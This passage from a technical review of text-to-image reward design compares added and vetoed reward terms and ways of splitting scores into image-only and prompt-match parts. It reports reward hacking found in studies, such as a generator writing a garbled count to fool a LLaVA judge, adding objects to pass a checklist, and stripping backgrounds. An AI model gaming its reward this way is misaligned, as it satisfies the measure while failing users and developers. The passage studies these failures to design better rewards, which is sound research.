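r(x, c) = exp(Δa) · s if s > 0.2, and 0 otherwise

where Δa is the aesthetic gain over a picture made from the original prompt. The exponential keeps the reward positive for every picture that passes, so a match always earns more than a failure.

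With this reward and ordinary group-relative training, average similarity fell from 0.27 to 0.24. The gate doesn't prevent this because both values are above the threshold. The factor s discourages it only weakly, since an aesthetic gain of 0.12 points is enough to offset the fall. Promptist's penalty would subtract 0.6 points for the same fall, if the two teams' CLIP scores are comparable.

When Shekhawat and colleagues rewarded pictures only for passing the gate, similarity to the prompt stayed at 0.26. Their own method, which also rewards pictures for differing from others in the group, lowered it to between 0.21 and 0.23 with the same gate reward. A gate guarantees only that similarity meets its threshold, and training lowers similarity toward that threshold whenever doing so increases another reward. A threshold of 0.27 would limit this drop, but it would probably reject around half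 of the original model's pictures.

The most direct comparison of adding and gating comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on several rewards:

- **Preference:** either PickScore or a new model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures from different generators.
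- **Faithfulness:** the share of yes answers from a vision-language model to a checklist about the prompt, with about 18 questions per prompt.
- **Constraints:** a similar checklist for unwanted additions, used only when the prompt calls for strict adherence.

They normalised these rewards separately and added them with equal weights. The tuned model sometimes added garbled text or turned illustrations into photographs, so they built detectors for both faults. They tried the detectors as another added reward and as a veto, which cancels any positive preference reward for a faulty picture but adds no reward for avoiding the fault. The table gives each model's win rate against the original FLUX.2, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

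| Rewards used in training | With Arena preference model | With PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 51% | 46% |
| Faithfulness only | 37% | 37% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 59% | 58% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64% | 58% |
| All three, with detectors added | 53% | 42% |
| All three, with detectors as a veto | 63% | 57% |

Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards worked better than using either alone. The model trained only on faithfulness lost most of its comparisons, partly because its pictures became less detailed. Quality dropped in a similar way under TextNorm.

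The veto beat the added term by 11 points with one preference model and 15 with the other, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, also preferred it in both cases. Overall, the veto did no better than leaving the detectors out, but it avoided the harm the added term caused. Ban and colleagues used a veto so that the generator couldn't earn reward just by satisfying the detectors. But faithfulness accounted for 16% of the veto model's wins, compared with 9% for the model trained without detectors. Averaging the weights of those two models raised the win rate to 66% with the Arena preference model. These figures come from one training run per setting, and the same Gemini judge chose the best of five checkpoints.

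The veto covers only the two faults. One of them, drawing a photograph when the prompt asked for another style, is a failure to follow the prompt, but faithfulness in general is still just a term added to the reward. A beautiful picture without the requested toad would lose faithfulness reward but keep all of its preference reward. Extending the veto to the checklist's most important questions would test whether a veto is better than an added term at getting the generator to draw the requested subject.

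## When does a reward that reads the prompt still fail to protect it?

A scorer can take the prompt as an input and still base most of its score on the picture alone. The remedy works only if failing to follow the prompt lowers the score by more than an attractive picture can raise it. To check whether a scorer meets this condition, we need to separate the part of its score that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't.

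### The image-only reward inside a scorer

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, define the image-only part of a reward as its average over prompts, and the match part as whatever is left:

r_img(x) = average of r(x, c′) over prompts c′

r_match(x, c) = r(x, c) − r_img(x)

One case is the cat and toad example with a reward that adds an aesthetic score to a match term with λ = 1, which is one of the sums that failed without a penalty.

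| Picture | Score under "cat" | Score under "toad" | Image-only part | Match part under "toad" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Toad | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

Under "toad", the cat picture is 2 points ahead on the image-only part and 1 point behind on the match part, so it wins by 1. The KL-regularised optimum treats the two parts as separate rewards:

p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp(r_img(x)/β) · exp(r_match(x, c)/β)

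The first exponential has the same effect as the aesthetic score alone, multiplying the odds of a cat by 2,981 at β = 0.25. For the prompt "toad", the second divides those odds by 55, leaving cats in 36% of images, as calculated earlier. The same split applies to any scorer. Even a large vision-language model that processes every word of the prompt has an average score for each image across prompts, and that average acts as a prompt-independent reward.

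A developer who wants attractive pictures needs a reward with an image-only part. But the generator may learn to ignore the prompt when that part varies more than the match part.

### Measuring the split by shuffling prompts

Anyone who can run a scorer can estimate how the score gap between two pictures made for the same prompt splits into an image-only gap and a match gap. They score both pictures under that prompt, then again under prompts borrowed from other pictures. The average gap under the borrowed prompts estimates the image-only gap, and subtracting it from the gap under the original prompt leaves the match gap.

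Gaps are more useful here than raw scores because some prompts get higher scores than others. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) generated 20 images for each prompt and found that the mean preference score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. A bonus that depends only on the prompt raises r_match but cancels in the gap.

The choice of borrowed prompts matters here, as it did for TextNorm's contrasting prompts. Shuffling unrelated prompts may make the match part look large, so near-misses, such as "two toads" in place of "three toads", give a better idea of what the scorer protects.

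*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives examples in which CLIP and HPSv2.1 assign nearly the same score to different pictures for one prompt. Normalisation within the group magnifies whatever differences remain. Suppose the image-only part of the reward has three times the standard deviation of the match part within a group, and the two are uncorrelated. The image-only part then makes up 90% of the variance. After normalisation, a picture gains 0.95 for each standard deviation of improvement on the image-only part and 0.32 for each on the match part, however close the raw scores were.

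### The same split in language reward models

Reward models for chatbots, which score a response to a prompt, have the same weakness. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs of responses from two of its training datasets. They replaced each pair's prompt with others from the dataset. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred around their original values.

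Mao and colleagues attribute this to how such models learn. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the loss falls as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. Since a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, a model can fit the data without using the prompt. Image preference data has the same form.

They don't measure the prompt-free part with a plain average, because a few extreme scores can dominate it. In their example, the first response scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and zero otherwise, while the second scores one on all the other prompts. The averages are about 1,000 and 1, yet the second response is better 99.9% of the time. They instead choose the prompt-free gap d so that

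average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = 1/2

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a score gap into the probability that a person prefers the first response. A binary search finds d without training another model. In the example it is about −1, correctly favouring the second response. When all the gaps are small, d is close to their mean, and when they are large it is closer to their median. For the cats and toads, both methods give a gap of 2.

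Mao and colleagues give a pair's real prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight among randomly chosen prompts. They then train the reward model first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and postpone those with a large gap, which would mostly reinforce a preference the model already applies regardless of the prompt.

They tested this on data in which the preferred response was the longer one 80% of the time. The new method averaged 55.8% accuracy on Reward-Bench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 50.6% for ordinary training. In a second experiment, they took some of the original examples, added "Give a response that is as short as possible" or the opposite to the prompt, and reversed the preference to match. Only a model that uses the prompt can fit both versions. On this mixture, ordinary training reached 46.4% and the new method reached 51.6%, while training without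 the added examples reached 52.0%.

On ordinary preference data, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%. The split assumes that the two parts add up to the full reward, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every reward model, so they use the split to choose training data and don't use the prompt-related part as a score. The calculation doesn't require the outputs to be text, so a similar approach could work for image scorers.

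### Same picture, two captions

Su and colleagues isolate the match part of image scorers differently, by giving the scorer one picture with a right caption and a wrong one and checking which caption scores higher. The picture is the same for both captions, so r_img cancels exactly. The table compares this with the usual test, in which the scorer picks the picture that people preferred. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

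| Scorer | Preferred picture | Right caption, average of eight tests | Same objects, different arrangement | Positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 50.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 97.0% |

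The four older scorers were no better than chance, or barely better, at judging objects' positions. If a picture shows the cup to the left of the plate when it should be on the right according to the prompt, their scores don't reliably fall, so training on them doesn't protect that detail.

HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training on human preferences. The last two rows show that this training made it 10 points better at predicting which picture people like and 13 points worse at picking the right caption.

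Part of the reason may be what annotators were asked to judge. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a preference dataset whose annotators ranked pictures on both quality and match to the text, with quality taking precedence. Even when annotators care about the match, the two pictures in a pair usually also differ in style and flaws, so a scorer can predict many of the votes from appearance.

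Su and colleagues tried to preserve the base model's skill by training fewer weights or by averaging the weights from before and after preference training, but neither worked well. Adding data worked better. They turned about 37,000 examples from visual question-answering datasets into pairs with one picture and two captions, and mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. The resulting scorer predicted preferences about as well as HPSv3 and was much better at choosing between captions. When it selected the best of 50 pictures from FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% of its choices passed the GenEval checks, compared with 75.7% for the next-best scorer.

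Training on caption pairs strengthens the match part of the reward but doesn't limit the image-only part. Su and colleagues point out that adding any function of the picture to the reward leaves the training loss on these pairs unchanged. A scorer trained this way could identify the right caption every time and still give a higher score to a beautiful picture of something else.

### When the prompt asks for something unattractive

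The image-only and match parts are easiest to compare when they favour different pictures. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by asking for pictures that most people would rate poorly. A language model rewrote 300 captions of everyday scenes so that each requested two to four qualities that rating guidelines treat as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood.

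Several generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. Each scorer then rated both pictures against the rewritten prompt. Ratings from a large vision-language model determined which picture counted as the better match for that prompt. These ratings agreed closely with people's (weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

HPSv3 chose the better-fitting picture only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward, 84% for the first version of HPS and 85% for PickScore. CLIP and BLIP, a similar model, had no preference training and reached 91% and 97%, so the prompts were not too complicated for small models to match. One weakness of the test is that the right answer was nearly always the less attractive picture, so a scorer that simply favoured ugly pictures would also have done well.

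In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The scorers had to choose the face that matched a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
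| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 beat the older preference scorers at picking the right caption for a fixed picture, yet it did worst in both of Guo and colleagues' tests. The part of its score that measures how well the picture matches the prompt is probably stronger than in the older scorers, but the part that depends only on the image is strong enough to outweigh it. A picture that doesn't match the prompt loses points, but fewer than it gains by being more attractive.

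The gap was larger for real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Although the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For photographs imitating degraded film, the gap was 13.2 points. The generated pictures may also differ from the photographs in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

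They also shuffled the captions of about 10,000 paintings. BLIP's average match score was 0.996 when the paintings had their own captions and 0.086 after the shuffle. BLIP's score for these paintings therefore depends almost entirely on whether the caption matches, at least when the wrong captions describe quite different paintings.

### From scorers to generators

Generators trained on preference scores show the same bias. Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX.1 that *DanceGRPO*'s developers had tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its picture met the request no better than the one it had made from the original caption. They also asked for faces with particular emotions and scored the results with BLIP. After tuning, the score for anger fell from 0.51 to 0.27, while the score for happiness rose from 0.50 to 0.61. CLIP is good at recognising such requests,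 but including it in the reward didn't prevent this, perhaps because its weight in the sum was too small.

Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore did not significantly reduce how often it met the rewritten prompts. PickScore had also done much better than HPSv2.1 at judging those prompts, so a scorer's results on this kind of test may help predict the effect of training on that scorer.

The DRaFT model trained on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score failed in a milder way. It learned to draw a raccoon washing dishes, but sometimes added detail when the prompt called for a simpler style. The mix apparently penalised a missing raccoon more than unwanted detail. Another DRaFT model, trained on HPSv2 with only the names of 45 animals as prompts, applied its new style to quite different subjects too. This would make sense if the style came mainly from the image-only part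 of the reward.

Su and colleagues show a similar example from a generator trained on HPSv3. The prompt called for a flat vector logo on a white background, and the generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

A stronger starting model doesn't remove the problem. Ban and colleagues repeated their experiments on Ideogram 4, which led the open models on Arena's public ranking. After training on a preference reward and a reward for legible text, the model won only 27% of comparisons with the original when scored with their own preference model, and 33% when scored with PickScore. Adding the faithfulness and constraint rewards raised these figures to 55% and 54%.

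### A conflict in the evidence on HPS

Hong and colleagues used HPSv2 as the reward to train Janus-Pro-1B, a small generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. Aesthetic scores rose during the run, but prompt-following fell, as measured by an object detector and ORM. They plot only the first 1,200 of about 3,000 steps because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

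Their results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge, seem to contradict this. WISE measures how consistent a picture is with its prompt, and this score rose from 0.242 to 0.296 after training on HPSv2.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with ArtifactReward added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.300 |
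| Object detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.315 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.334 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.334 |

Both results could be right if they concern different aspects of the prompt. In Su and colleagues' caption tests, HPSv2 was right 92% of the time when the wrong caption added an object or attribute missing from the picture, but only 50% of the time on positions. Training on it could therefore improve which objects and attributes a picture shows without protecting the layout. The object detector checks layout and counts, whereas a WISE prompt may only need the right kind of thing to appear.

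That can't be the whole explanation, because the conflict isn't limited to HPSv2. Training on the object detector lowered the aesthetic score during the run but raised WISE's aesthetics rating from 0.379 to 0.440. Every reward in the table raised every WISE rating. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model may draw so poorly that almost any training makes its subjects easier to recognise, or the judge may rate a clearer picture higher on every question.

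The last column also supports this, because adding ArtifactReward raised consistency in all four cases even though it takes only the picture as input. Pictures with fewer duplicated limbs and merged objects could be easier to match to their prompts, or the judge could simply rate better-looking pictures higher.

The rise from 0.242 to 0.296 therefore doesn't show that HPSv2 protects the prompt in general, nor does the falling detector score show that the model had stopped using the prompt. It would help to have a judge pick each picture's prompt from a list of similar prompts, with separate tests for subjects, counts and positions. Running the same tests on a model that starts out better would show whether the gain survives there.

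### Satisfying the match cheaply

Rewards that score only how well the image matches the prompt have the opposite problem. Black and colleagues trained a generator with a reward that relied on LLaVA to interpret the picture. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image showed eight turtles below a garbled version of "six turtles". LLaVA used the writing as evidence of the count, so a wrong count didn't lower the score. Writing a rough word is presumably easier for the generator than drawing exactly six turtles.

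A checklist can reward a similar shortcut. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a preference reward with a checklist for faithfulness. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 with this combined reward, then prompted it for a scene in which children's toys appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes it easier to answer yes when the checklist asks whether toys are present, but it breaks the instruction that they appear only as steam.

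Ban and colleagues' constraint reward penalises such additions. When they applied it to every prompt, not just those that call for strict adherence, it also removed harmless scenery, in one case leaving a flat white background. The win rate against the original model was then 60% instead of 64% with their own preference model, and 52% instead of 58% with PickScore.

CLIP's score can discourage detail even when the extra detail fits the prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, approximate it as

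CLIP(x, c) ≈ I(x; c) / √( I(c) · I(x) )

where I(x; c) is the information the picture and text share, and I(c) and I(x) are the amounts in each. Suppose a prompt contains 10 bits. A plain picture has 20 bits and shares 8 of them with the prompt, which gives a score of 0.57. A richer one has 40 bits and shares 9, so it covers more of the prompt, but it scores only 0.45. The formula is an analogy with cosine similarity, since CLIP doesn't count bits, but it does describe how unrequested detail could lower the score.

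To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model add detail to users' prompts, generated pictures from the refined prompts, and scored those pictures against the original prompts. They often scored lower than plainer pictures under CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward. But the effect seems to depend on the comparison. In a separate test against pictures that people had preferred in an older dataset, PickScore rated the refined picture higher 75% of the time, and CLIP only 53%. Ba and colleagues also assume that users want the added detail, but someone who asked for a simple drawing wouldn't.

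Training made CLIP's bias more visible. When Ba and colleagues used CLIP as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18 in a run they describe as a crash. Their alternative caps the reward for matching the prompt, so a picture that already contains everything in the prompt isn't penalized for showing more. They multiply this capped reward by HP, a quality score computed from the picture alone. Training on HP alone gave the highest aesthetic score, 6.45. Their table compares the models on aesthetics and file size, neither of which involves the prompt, so it doesn't show whether training on HP alone reduced prompt alignment.

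Hong and colleagues found that training on an object detector or on ORM led to simple pictures centred on the requested objects. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on the GenEval checks, which use an object detector. The share of checks passed rose from 20% to 98%, but backgrounds were simplified or missing, sometimes very early in the run.

Unlike the miscounted turtles, a bare scene can meet every condition of the remedy. The prompt "A photo of four stop signs" doesn't mention a street, so four signs on a blank background satisfy it, and the mutual information between prompt and picture may even have risen. But the model no longer includes the things users expect without asking, such as a background. A reward for matching the prompt doesn't cover them, and the original model included them only because its training pictures did.

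In Liang and colleagues' experiments, adding HPSv2.1 to the GenEval reward kept the requested objects and brought back fuller scenes. But it also brings back a part of the reward that depends only on the image, so the developer again has to make sure that a more attractive picture can't raise the reward by more than a missing stop sign lowers it.
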